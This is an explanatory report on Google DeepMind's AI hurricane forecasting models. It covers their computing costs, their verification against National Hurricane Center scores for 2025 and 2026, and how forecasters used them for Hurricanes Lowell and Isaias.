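The mini version is a cheap way to practise because it runs on a free TPU (Google's AI chip) in Colab, an online notebook service. In *WeatherNext 2 Mini*, kashif writes that a small graphics card or even an ordinary processor is enough. Each mini edition has one network instead of four. The newest edition's data end in 2023, so the storms of 2024 are a fair test.

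### What the computing costs

The full-size model takes just under one minute on a single TPU to make one 15-day forecast, according to its developers. A 50-member ensemble therefore takes up to 50 TPU-minutes, and the 1,000-member ensemble that Google now runs would take up to 1,000 TPU-minutes, or about 17 TPU-hours. Running the larger ensemble four times a day would take up to about 67 TPU-hours.

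The ensemble members don't depend on each other, so they are easy to split among chips. About 34 TPUs could finish 1,000 members in half an hour. An ordinary processor is much slower. In kashif's test, one six-hour step took 96 seconds, so a 15-day forecast would take 96 minutes and 50 of them would take 80 hours. That is fast enough to study one member for a past storm, but too slow for live forecasting.

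These figures leave out tracking and data transfer. The 87 million values from one step take about 350 megabytes at four bytes each. One 15-day member comes to about 20 gigabytes, 50 members to about a terabyte, and 1,000 members to about 20 terabytes. A service that wants only storm tracks can avoid most of the storage by running the tracker as the model produces its maps, then deleting them.

A university department can afford a 50-member run, but running 1,000 members regularly takes a substantial budget. For a service that only wants guidance on the next storm, Weather Lab's tracks are the better choice if the terms allow it, because they are free and Google maintains the system that produces them. Running the model makes sense for someone who needs a forecast Google doesn't offer, such as one from a slightly altered analysis to test how much the storm's path depends on the starting conditions.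 It also makes sense for a service that can't accept Google's terms or doesn't want its forecasts to depend on them.

The service no longer needs Google's servers, but it still needs a new analysis from ECMWF every six hours. If that analysis is late or poor, the local forecast will be too.

### What WeatherNext 3 changes

WeatherNext 3 starts a new forecast every hour, whereas WeatherNext 2 starts one every six hours. WeatherNext 3 can do this because it takes in satellite images as well as ECMWF's analysis. Rasp and colleagues give the example of a forecaster at 14:00 UTC. The newest analysis is then from 06:00, so the model uses ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and adds hourly satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00.

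Rasp and colleagues found that hourly starts gave two to three hours more notice of rain, with forecasts as good as before. They scored the cyclone forecasts only from the usual six-hourly starts, so their results don't show whether hourly starts help with cyclones. The extra runs reach only 48 hours ahead. The main runs reach 15 days but arrive almost an hour later than WeatherNext 2's, with the midnight run arriving at 07:45 UTC.

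The new model also has a finer grid, at about 10 kilometres for most surface weather and 5 kilometres for temperature and humidity near the ground. But it still predicts cyclones on the old quarter-degree grid, so the finer grid doesn't mean it resolves a hurricane's core.

WeatherNext 3 improves cyclone forecasts only modestly. Rasp and colleagues compared the two models on storms worldwide in 2024, and in their results section they describe the improvements in path and strength as "relatively small, but consistent". That description fits the evidence better than the claim in their introduction that WeatherNext 3 "substantially improves" cyclone forecasts. Forecasts of storm size improved more, mainly between one and three days ahead.

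WeatherNext 3 tends to understate the uncertainty in cyclone strength and size, more so than WeatherNext 2, because its ensemble is too narrow. The new model is larger, and Rasp and colleagues suspect that it may have learned some details of past storms too closely. It also combines two separately trained networks instead of four. To compensate, they randomly switch off parts of the network in each ensemble member, which widens the spread but apparently not enough for cyclones.

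An ensemble with too little spread matters most when estimating the chance of the worst outcomes. Suppose forecast errors in wind speed follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 knots, but the ensemble's spread is only 12. The true chance that the storm will be at least 30 knots stronger than the average forecast is about 2.3%, but the ensemble gives about 0.6%. An emergency manager who acts when the risk reaches 1% would do nothing. A service that uses only the average forecast would gain a little from WeatherNext 3, but one that uses the probabilities should test them before relying on them.

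Most services don't have this choice for now. Google says the storm tracks in Weather Lab come from WeatherNext Cyclones, not WeatherNext 3, and the gridded data from WeatherNext 3 contain no cyclone maps. A service that wants WeatherNext 3's cyclone forecasts would apparently have to get them directly from Google.

Outside users cannot run WeatherNext 3 themselves. In late November 2026, Google's page of open models listed WeatherNext 2, Gen and Graph but not WeatherNext 3, and van Weelie (2026) states in *Google Launches WeatherNext 3 and Lyria 3.5* that the model is not open source. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, the forecasts are available through Google's own services. Google has made the satellite images that the model uses openly available, so if it ever releases the weights, outside users will already have one of the two inputs. The other input is still ECMWF's analysis.

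## Checking the forecasts against observed storms

The most thorough public comparison of Google's forecasts with other guidance is NHC's annual verification report. Cangialosi and colleagues published the 2025 edition in March 2026. Google's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than NHC's forecasters at most lead times in 2025. On intensity, it roughly matched them in the Atlantic and did worse in the eastern Pacific. Preliminary scores for 2026 show a larger lead on track than in 2025 at long lead times.

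### What makes a comparison fair

Some storms are much harder to forecast than others, so a model that has no forecasts for the hard ones gets a lower average error without being more accurate. NHC therefore counts a forecast only if every model in the comparison has one for the same storm and time. Because Google's forecasts were missing early in the 2025 season, NHC excluded the first storms of the year for every model. In the eastern Pacific, this and smaller gaps reduced the number of forecasts compared at the 12-hour lead time from 262 to 180.

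Under this rule, a model isn't penalized for losing a storm that other models keep, because that case drops out of every model's average. One referee asked for hit rates for this reason in the *Peer Review File*. In the *Nature* paper, Alet and colleagues calculate an ensemble's average track only while at least 30% of its members still contain the storm.

NHC counts a forecast only if the best track lists the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast starts and at the time being forecast. Because best tracks are smoothed, the recorded centre can be five to ten miles from where the eye really was. This difference matters for a one-day forecast with an error of about 30 miles, though it affects every model.

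WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on best-track intensities, so it predicts the value a specialist would later record. A physics-based model calculates its own wind speed, which may be consistently higher or lower than that value. This difference may explain some of Google's lead over the regional models. Predicting the best-track value still helps forecasters, because NHC scores the official forecast against it.

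A fair test also uses only forecasts that were available to forecasters in time. NHC therefore scores late-arriving runs, which may be up to 12 hours old, after shifting them to the current forecast time. A 120-hour forecast in NHC's tables normally comes from hour 126 of the previous run. Raw tracks from Weather Lab are fair to compare with another model's raw tracks, but not with the official forecast.

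Live forecasts can't include storms from the training years, but a single season contains few independent cases. With one forecast every six hours, a ten-day storm produces about 20 overlapping five-day forecasts. The Atlantic comparison for 2025 has 59 five-day forecasts, which could have come from three such storms. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Melissa alone raised the five-day Atlantic track errors of the main US global model, the GFS, by roughly 20–30%. NHC's tables give averages without error margins, so a gap of a few per cent at five days is weak evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

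### Track error, intensity error and skill

Track error is the distance along the Earth's surface between the forecast position of a storm's centre and its best-track position at that time. NHC gives it in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track maximum winds, so forecasts of 90 and 110 knots for a 100-knot storm both have an error of 10 knots. The average of these errors doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too strong or too weak, so NHC reports that separately. Its five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 were on average 8.8 knots too weak.

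Skill compares a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track is CLIPER5, which uses only past storms and the storm's recent motion. Decay-SHIFOR5 is the equivalent baseline for intensity, and it also weakens the storm over land. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average three-day track error was 293.5 nautical miles for CLIPER5, 81.4 for NHC and 66.5 for GDMI. Skill is the percentage reduction in error from the baseline, so NHC's skill was 72% and GDMI's was 77%. Cangialosi and colleagues call GDMI's lead slight, which is reasonable for five points of skill, but its error was 18% smaller than NHC's.

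Skill helps to show whether a large error comes from a poor forecast or from storms that were hard to predict. In 2025, NHC's three-day intensity error was 14.6 knots in the Atlantic and 10.5 knots in the eastern Pacific. But the baseline's error was also much larger in the Atlantic, at 31.0 knots against 19.3, so NHC's skill was higher there, at 53% against 46%. Skill is negative when a forecast's error is larger than the baseline's. For example, ECMWF's global model had a two-day intensity error of 18.6 knots in the eastern Pacific, compared with 16.8 knots for the baseline.

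The CLIPER5 baseline is a better guide to how hard a track is to forecast at short range than at long range. In an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in NHC's one-day track errors, but only 23% of the variation in its five-day errors.

### Scoring the whole ensemble

GDMI is the average of Google's ensemble, so its error carries no information about whether the members' spread was right. The fair energy score takes the spread into account. For N members at positions xᵢ and a storm observed at y, it is

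(1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − [1 / (2N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first part is the members' average distance from the storm, and the second is half their average distance from one another. A lower score is better.

Suppose all positions lie on a line, with the storm at 0. Three members at 20, 40 and 90 nautical miles have an average distance of 50 from the storm. The distances between them are 20, 50 and 70 nautical miles, which average 46.7. Subtracting half of that from 50 gives a score of about 26.7. Members at 45, 50 and 55 have the same average distance from the storm but are only 6.7 nautical miles apart on average, so they score about 46.7.

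The average position is 50 miles off in both cases, so a comparison of ensemble averages would rate them equal. But the second ensemble's members were clustered tightly in the wrong place, none of them closer than 45 miles to the storm. A wider spread doesn't always improve the score. If the storm had been at the 50-mile mark instead, the tight ensemble would have scored better, at 0 compared with about 3.3 for the wide one.

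"Fair" means that the score is corrected for ensemble size. The formula averages over pairs of different members. Dividing by N² instead would also count each member's zero distance from itself, which makes a small ensemble seem narrower than it is. With that version, the members at 20, 40 and 90 would score 34.4. The correction matters when someone compares Google's 1,000-member ensemble with one of 50 members.

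Google trained the network on a special case of this score, with two members and a single quantity. It applied this loss to values on the maps, not to storm positions.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how HurriLab, a weather company in North Carolina, used the score for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 and found that Google's models did better than the others. Establishing that an ensemble's spread is right takes many storms, because even a well-calibrated ensemble will sometimes miss badly on a single one.

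### The 2025 season

The tables give average errors for 2025 from Cangialosi and colleagues. HCCA is the bias-correcting blend of models that forecasters had long trusted most.

Track error in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: GDMI | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: NHC | E. Pacific: GDMI | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
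| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

Intensity error in knots:

| Lead time | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: GDMI | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: NHC | E. Pacific: GDMI | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
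| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI's track errors were 15–18% smaller than NHC's from one to three days ahead. This advantage had almost disappeared by four days, and HCCA had the smallest errors at five. The pattern was reversed in the eastern Pacific, where GDMI had no advantage at one day, but its errors were 27% smaller than NHC's at four days and 22% smaller at five. GDMI did better at those ranges even though it was one of NHC's most accurate years for track in that basin, with record low errors from one to five days ahead. The difference between the two basins may be due to chance, because few storms last long enough to supply five-day forecasts.

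The intensity results are weaker. In NHC's final figures, Google's model beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at three of eight lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours) and tied it at 72 hours, although Local 10 reported that it won at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific it was behind both NHC and HCCA at every lead time, with a three-day skill of 33% against NHC's 46%. The regional model HAFS had the smallest errors of the individual models at four and five days.

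Even so, it is remarkable that a model with a 28-kilometre grid matched NHC's forecasters on Atlantic storm intensity in its first season. The season was also hard to forecast, with the baseline's errors up to 90% above their five-year average and storms strengthening rapidly 23 times.

NHC scores forecasts of rapid intensification with the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of episodes that were forecast, observed or both. A forecaster who predicts ten episodes, gets six right and fails to predict four others scores 6/14, or 0.43. In their preview of the 2025 Atlantic results, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecast scored higher on this index than any model available in real time. GDMI's score was similar to that of HWRF, the older regional model.

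The full ensemble may be more useful here than its average. If half the members predict a storm of 120 knots and half predict 80, the average is 100, which none of them predicted. Mark DeMaria of Colorado State University scored the ensemble's probabilities over both basins in 2025. According to Local 10, Google's ensemble was the best system tested for predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter range.

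NHC's forecasters could see GDMI when they wrote most of the official forecasts in these tables, so those forecasts aren't independent of GDMI. The forecasters also try to keep the official track consistent, because businesses and emergency managers find it hard to plan around a track that swings back and forth every six hours. They often move the track only part of the way towards new guidance, which makes it somewhat less accurate when the new guidance turns out to be right. NHC measures this consistency for its own forecasts and several models. Its official forecasts were more consistent than HCCA over 2023–25, but the comparison doesn't include GDMI.

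### The 2026 season

The most detailed 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at NHC, who compared the models up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that GDMI had the smallest track errors of all publicly available guidance, up to 30% smaller than NHC's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were more accurate than both.

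Franklin's averages combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, which was much more active that year. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. Isaias formed in October, so the September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms by the end of the season, ten of which became hurricanes, according to NOAA figures in Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). Most of the intensity result, and probably most of the five-day track result, therefore comes from Pacific storms.

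That makes 2025 hard to compare. Across both basins in that year's tables, GDMI's average five-day track error, weighted by the number of forecasts, was about 6% lower than NHC's. If every storm had been in the eastern Pacific, the gap would have been only 22%, so the mix of oceans can't by itself explain a 30% lead. Either the 2026 storms suited the model better or the forecasts improved.

The intensity result also looks better than in 2025. GDMI's intensity forecasts were clearly worse than NHC's in the eastern Pacific that year, but matched them in 2026 in a sample made up mostly of Pacific storms. The improvement could plausibly come from the new tracker Google introduced late in the 2025 season or from differences between the two years' storms, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

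Lowry reported that by mid-October, after Isaias, Google's model was still more accurate than the official track forecast across all storms in both oceans, according to Franklin's preliminary figures. Searches up to early December found no later comparison covering the season to the end of November, and no 2026 edition of NHC's preview, which in 2025 had called Google's model "very useful". If NHC keeps to the previous year's timetable, its full report on 2026 will appear around the end of March 2027.

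Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, also publishes charts of forecast errors, but a search found none comparing the 2026 models. McNoldy (2026) gives the average errors in NHC's own intensity forecasts for 2021–25, which were 8.3 miles per hour (about 7 knots) at one day, 13.7 (about 12 knots) at three days and 18.2 (about 16 knots) at five. These averages are a useful baseline for anyone who scores a model on only a few storms.

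### Which version the scores describe

NHC labels Google's forecasts GDMI regardless of which model produced them. In 2025 the model was WeatherNext Cyclones, and NHC's averages for that year combine forecasts made with the old and new trackers. Because the new tracker improves intensity forecasts, NHC's 2025 scores probably understate how accurately the released model and tracker can forecast intensity.

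Local 10 doesn't say which version was behind GDMI in 2026. For Franklin's September figures it was most likely still WeatherNext Cyclones, because Google announced WeatherNext 3 only three days before the period they cover ended. It is less clear which version produced the October figures. Google's documentation names WeatherNext Cyclones as the source of Weather Lab's tracks, but on 10 September Local 10 published a Weather Lab screenshot that it said showed tracks from an experimental 64-member WeatherNext 3 ensemble. Google was apparently displaying the newer model there by then, but the screenshot doesn't establish which model it was sending to NHC.

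The move to 1,000 members can't explain a large gain in track accuracy. If an ensemble is well calibrated, the typical error of its average is proportional to √(1 + 1/N), where N is the number of members. Going from 50 members to 1,000 reduces that error by only about 1%.

All of these scores are for forecasts that Google computed. Someone who runs the released weights with the same analyses and tracker should get similar results, but NHC's tables don't show whether they do.

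### How independent the evaluators are

NHC, Franklin and HurriLab are all outside Google, so it is tempting to call their results independent. But Google's citation for the *Nature* paper lists 32 authors, and nine of them worked at NHC, Colorado State University's research institute or the UK Met Office. They include many of the people who have scored the model:

- John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, two of the four authors of NHC's verification report. The other two, Brad Reinhart and Philippe Papin, are not authors of the *Nature* paper.
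- James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 comparisons.
- Mark DeMaria, who scored the forecasts of rapid intensification.
- Kate Musgrave, whose team evaluated the model before Weather Lab opened.
- Wallace Hogsett, who led NHC's adoption of AI models and founded HurriLab in June 2026.

They helped produce the paper and have a professional interest in its results holding up. Readers should know that, but Local 10's September article introduces Franklin without mentioning it. Co-authorship doesn't mean that Google paid them or had any control over their later scores, and there is no sign that any of them favoured the model. NHC's report includes the poor eastern Pacific intensity results as well as the good track results, in which a Google model beat the authors' own colleagues.

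The method also limits how far an evaluator can favour one model. The forecasts were filed before the storms ended, and the score is the distance from a published best track. NHC adopted its present intensity baseline in 2006, long before Google's model existed. An evaluator still chooses which models to include, whether to combine oceans and when to publish a season-to-date chart. Those choices matter more for Franklin's preliminary figures than for an annual report with fixed rules.

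People unconnected to the paper have mostly agreed with its findings, but have given fewer numbers. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that McNoldy rated the model among the best for path and strength by the end of the 2025 Atlantic season. The anonymous referee who tested Google's live forecasts reached a similar view on intensity but gave no scores in the review. Lowry has covered the model's record closely, using scores produced by Franklin, NHC and HurriLab.

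Developers of competing methods have a reason to look for the model's weaknesses, while the *Nature* team has a reason to favor it. Maier-Gerber and colleagues corrected for the weak winds in ECMWF's AI model, tested it on 2025 storms, and report intensity forecasts comparable to those of the leading AI systems. Wang, Chen and Luo (2026), in *TC-Next*, applied their own tracking method to WeatherNext Cyclones' weather forecasts for the western Pacific and got smaller intensity errors than Google's tracker did.

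A search found no season-wide scores for the Atlantic or the eastern and central Pacific in 2026 from anyone unconnected to the paper. Computing them would not require special access, because Weather Lab's archive has the forecast tracks and NHC publishes the best tracks.

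## Use in live US hurricane forecasts in 2026

Shortly before the 2026 season, the Miami Herald (2026) reported that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) considered AI "another tool in the toolbox". By October, NHC forecasters were writing in public bulletins that Google's model was one of their two best guides to a storm's path that year. As in 2025, they used forecasts that Google had computed and sent to them.

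### How Google's forecast reaches the official one

Forecasters always work with a run of Google's model that is several hours old. For example, when NHC issued a forecast for Hurricane Isaias just before 09:00 UTC on 8 October, the newest Google run available by the usual timetable was from 00:00. The main US global model has about the same delay, so Google's forecast is not at a disadvantage.

GDMI, NHC's adjusted version of that run, appears to forecasters as one track among many. The experimental workstation software can also show the full ensemble. A National Weather Service screenshot from 2025 shows Google's ensemble members in orange and those of NOAA's own AI ensemble in yellow.

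The forecaster then decides where to place the official track within the "guidance envelope", the range of the models' tracks. Iselle, an eastern Pacific storm in late August, is a routine example. In one discussion, the National Hurricane Center put the official track near the middle of the envelope, closest to GDMI and to HCCA, the bias-correcting blend. The forecasters set the storm's predicted strength at the upper end of the guidance. In another discussion, they warned that Iselle "might not quite make it to hurricane status".

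NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters "use that blend of the best models" because every storm poses different problems. Some of this blending is automatic, as in HCCA, and forecasters do the rest by judgement. NHC's discussions of Iselle and later storms cite HCCA and GDMI side by side without listing HCCA's components. If Google's forecast is one of those components, agreement between HCCA and GDMI is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate models.

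Forecasters usually move the official track in small steps, a practice they call continuity. According to Local 10, they want to know that a shift in the models is a real trend before they make a big change.

A more accurate forecast can be harder to use if it shifts widely from one run to the next, as an invented example shows. Suppose five successive model runs place a storm's landfall 60 miles too far west, 50 too far east, 40 too far west, 30 too far east and 10 too far west. Over the same period, the official forecast is always too far west, by 80, 65, 50, 35 and 20 miles. The model's average error is smaller, at 38 miles compared with 50. But its predicted landfall moves 110 miles between the first two runs and then 90 miles back, while the official one moves 15 miles each time. A county that followed the model might order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again.

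### Hurricane Lowell

Lowell's danger to Hawaii depended on where the storm would turn north. On 30 August the official track still passed south of the islands, but the models disagreed widely about it, according to Big Island Video News' *Tropical Storm Lowell Update for Sunday, August 30* (2026). By the morning of 4 September, Lowell was a Category 4 hurricane about 610 miles south of Kauai. In its *Hurricane Lowell Special Advisory Number 34* (2026), the National Hurricane Center said it expected a sharp turn on Sunday, 6 September, and that the westernmost islands might need watches by Saturday.

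It was hard to predict where Hurricane Lowell would turn because high pressure was steering it less and a dip in the jet stream had not yet taken over. In *Hurricane Lowell to slowly turn toward the western Hawaiian Islands this weekend*, Norcross (2026) explained for FOX Weather that steering currents would be very light in between.

Big Island Video News' *Major Hurricane Lowell Update for Saturday at 8 a.m* (2026) reprints the forecasters' reasoning from early on 5 September. Most models showed the storm's centre passing 100 to 200 nautical miles west of Kauai County about three days later. HCCA and GDMI, which had "both been performing well for this storm", were on the eastern side of the range of model tracks. The forecasters gave the official track a "slight eastward nudge".

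The guidance had moved east again by the following afternoon. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 44* (2026), forecaster Papin placed HCCA, Google's GDMI and the regional HAFS models on the eastern side and moved the official track "a little more eastward". The new track took the centre roughly 80 nautical miles west of Niihau late on Monday. NHC also issued a Hurricane Watch for Kauai and Niihau, which Papin attributed to the eastward shift in the guidance and the storm's larger wind field on that side. Google's forecast was therefore part of the case for both the watch and the track change.

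Lowell skirted the western islands and left tens of thousands of homes and businesses without power, according to CBS News' *Hurricane Lowell passing just west of Hawaii* (2026).

Former NHC branch chief James Franklin later compared the forecasts for Lowell. Through 8 September, GDMI had much lower track errors than any other guidance, including the official forecast. But in the five days before the storm's closest approach to Hawaii, GDMI's forecasts of its position at that time jumped around, while NHC's moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had "homed in" on the track faster than GDMI, "with better timing consistency".

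Both findings can be true. The average error covers Lowell's whole track, much of it over open ocean, where a 50-mile error harmed nobody. Franklin's second comparison covers successive forecasts for a single moment, the one that mattered most to people on Kauai. A model can have the lowest average error even if its forecasts for the part of the track near land settle late. But this is only one storm, and Franklin judged consistency from a chart rather than measuring it.

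Google's ensemble design may have contributed to the jumps. All members of a run start from the same two analyses, so an error in those analyses can shift all the forecasts in the same direction, and adding members won't average it out. When steering currents are as light as Lowell's were, a small change in the analysis could move the forecast turn a long way.

### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias formed in the southern Gulf on 6 October and became the season's first Atlantic hurricane. According to Lowry, early forecasts from physics-based models showed a weaker, slower storm striking Louisiana or Mississippi, while those from AI models showed a stronger, faster one striking Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

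The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued its first forecast, *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), about 76 hours before landfall. Forecasters expected the storm to become a hurricane by Thursday and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. According to Klos's *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* (2026), the initial forecast was for a Category 2 landfall between New Orleans and Panama City Beach. That range covered about 250 miles of coast, wide enough to include most of the landfalls that either group of models predicted, but NHC already had the right day and category.

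Twelve hours later, the official forecast track put the storm near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026). Isaias eventually struck Destin, Florida, about 95 miles east of Mobile.

NHC moved the track east late on the morning of 7 October, but the new track still lay west of both GDMI and HCCA. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the centre also issued coastal watches because of the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance. The watches let forecasters prepare people for what those forecasts predicted before moving the official track all the way east to match.

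That evening, about 46 hours before landfall, forecasters replaced much of the watch with a hurricane warning. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 6* (2026) lists the warning's limits as Ocean Springs, Mississippi, and the line between Bay and Gulf counties in Florida, about 200 miles apart, with Destin between them.

Papin also wrote the next forecast and explained it in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). The physics-based models still lay farther west and the AI models farther east. The official track relied more on GDMI and HCCA, which Papin called "our best performing track guidance this year". The track had hardly changed since the previous forecast because the guidance hadn't changed much.

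A straight line between Papin's forecast positions crosses the coast near the Alabama–Florida border at about 02:30 UTC on 10 October. Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 01:30, with winds of 105 miles per hour. The forecast, made 40 hours ahead, therefore put landfall about an hour too late and 65 miles too far west. Papin had expected winds of 105 miles per hour on Friday afternoon and some weakening before landfall, so the strength forecast was close.

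The 65-mile error was in the direction of the physics-based models' tracks. A track closer to Google's forecast would probably have been more accurate, but the error made little practical difference because Destin was already under a hurricane warning.

### How the AI ensembles compared for Isaias

HurriLab scored several ensembles on Isaias with the fair energy score and checked their landfall forecasts. Lowry divides the results into three groups.

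| Ensembles | Track score | Landfall |
|---|---|---|
| Google's current versions | Best at every forecast time, almost tied with one another | Closest to Destin, and within a few hours three days ahead |
| ECMWF's and NOAA's AI ensembles | Well ahead of the physics-based ensembles | Better than the physics-based ensembles on place and time |
| ECMWF's and NOAA's physics-based ensembles | Worst, with track errors more than double the five-year average | Too far west, and a day or more too late |

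The timing errors may have been more dangerous. A family that relied on the physics-based ensembles could have planned to leave on Saturday morning, but the hurricane struck on Friday evening. NHC's forecasters avoided this mistake from the first advisory.

All three AI systems did better than the physics-based ensembles, so the result supports AI forecasting in general as well as Google's model. The near-tie among Google's versions also suggests that the choice of version made little difference to the accuracy of Isaias track forecasts. But the ensembles were all forecasting the same turn in one storm, with one set of steering currents, so HurriLab's comparison is weak evidence of how they would rank in another storm.

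Hogsett, who founded HurriLab, said "No weather model will ever be perfect in my lifetime", but added that forecasters seem to be seeing "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades".

### Strength and storm formation

Google's model did less well at forecasting Isaias's strength. Brennan told Meszaros that NHC's forecast, which blended several models, was better and that Google's model still needed some work. Brennan gave no figures and didn't say whether the Google model's forecasts were too strong or too weak.

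NHC's forecast for Isaias on the morning of 8 October looked reasonable at the time. It expected the storm to strengthen quickly to just below Category 3, which was at the higher end of the guidance and close to both GDMI and HCCA. Papin called the strength forecast "somewhat tricky". Winds at different heights were pushing against the storm, and its eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye, kept forming and breaking up. But the water was warm and the air was moist enough for the storm to keep strengthening.

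HCCA's strength forecasts had also been more accurate than GDMI's over the season up to early September, so the problem was not limited to Isaias. Forecasters in 2026 had good reason to trust Google's model more on a storm's path than on its strength.

There is much less evidence on storm formation. On 11 August, AI models led by Google's suddenly began to predict that a tropical wave would develop in the Atlantic the following week, according to Local 10's *African wave train gains steam as forecast models shift* (2026). NHC gave a different disturbance ahead of that wave, 92L, a high chance of becoming at least a tropical depression within days. The models had already predicted limited longer-term prospects for 92L, and now predicted even weaker ones.

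The shift shows that Google's formation forecasts can change abruptly. It does not show whether the new forecast was right, and neither do NHC's track and strength scores or the *Nature* paper. A useful test would count how many storms the model predicted before they formed and how many it predicted that never formed. A search found no such count for the 2026 season.

### How far to follow the model

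Lowry makes the strongest case for relying on Google's model, calling it "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". Its track forecasts scored best for a second season, and for Isaias they had the right stretch of coast from the start, so forecasters can lose accuracy by moving only part of the way towards them. Local 10 reports that even Franklin, who prefers NHC's handling of Lowell, wants forecasters to find the right track early and give people more warning.

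NHC staff have sometimes said that the official forecast is better than any model. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett calls it "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". The 2025 track scores no longer support this at most lead times. Cangialosi makes a similar claim about accuracy and consistency in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, on a slide about five-day Atlantic track forecasts. The claim is more defensible there, since NHC narrowly beat GDMI at that range in 2025. Cangialosi also notes that the best model often changes from one season to the next.

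The better argument for human judgement is that a track isn't a complete forecast. Cangialosi shows an audience Google's forecast for Hurricane Melissa and asks, "Is this enough information to make decisions from?" People need to know about storm surge, rain and wind where they live. Brennan says part of the forecaster's job is to translate the hurricane forecast into hazards.

Forecasters also use information that Google's model doesn't have. For Isaias, Papin worked out the current wind speed from aircraft radar and an instrument dropped into the storm. For Lowell, aircraft measurements supported winds of about 100 knots, but Papin kept the estimate at 105 knots because the crew hadn't fully sampled the eastern side, where the strongest winds were likely to be.

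Cangialosi adds that AI models are "not good for analyzing environment", meaning the surrounding conditions that help or hinder a storm. Papin relied on such conditions in reasoning about Isaias's strength. This weakness is a good reason to keep consulting physics-based models even in a season when AI models forecast storm tracks more accurately.

The "black box" objection is harder to assess. Lowry says of AI models, "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong", and McNoldy admits that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". A forecaster who can see why a model predicts a turn can discount the turn if the reason looks doubtful. Google's model forecasts the surrounding winds, so a forecaster can at least check whether the storm track it predicts fits them. Its strength forecasts are harder to explain because they don't come from a simulation of the storm's core.

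The argument for consistency is strongest close to landfall, because a jump in the track can change which counties are under a warning after some people have already left home. Google's lead over NHC in 2026 was largest four and five days ahead, while NHC issued its watches and warnings for Isaias in the last two and a half days. Forecasters could therefore probably follow the model more closely at long range, where they have the most accuracy to gain and fewer people are acting on the exact track. They could still move the track gradually once alerts are in place.

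Lowell and Isaias don't show how closely forecasters should follow Google's model. A track closer to the model's would probably have improved the forecast for Isaias, but Franklin's comparison suggests that following every run for Lowell would have made the forecast near Hawaii less steady without making it settle any sooner.

### NOAA's own AI models

NOAA also runs three AI-based systems of its own. When it launched them in December 2025, NOAA said that it had made the first, AIGFS, by fine-tuning Google DeepMind's older GraphCast model on its own analyses. It then built the second, AIGEFS, from AIGFS. The three systems give NHC an alternative to Google's live forecasts, but they aren't independent of Google's work. iHeart's *Q&A* (2026) describes them:

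- AIGFS makes a single 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, with 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based GFS needs.
- AIGEFS is a 31-member AI ensemble. Its skill is comparable to that of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble, and it uses 9% of the computing.
- HGEFS combines the 31 members of AIGEFS with the 31 members of GEFS.

The 2026 hurricane season was the first for NOAA's AI ensemble. It forecast Isaias's track much better than GEFS did, though not as well as Google's model. HGEFS is at a disadvantage in a storm like Isaias because half its members come from GEFS, one of the ensembles that forecast a track too far west. Mixing the two kinds of model helps when their errors cancel, but it can make a forecast worse when one kind is right and the other is badly wrong.

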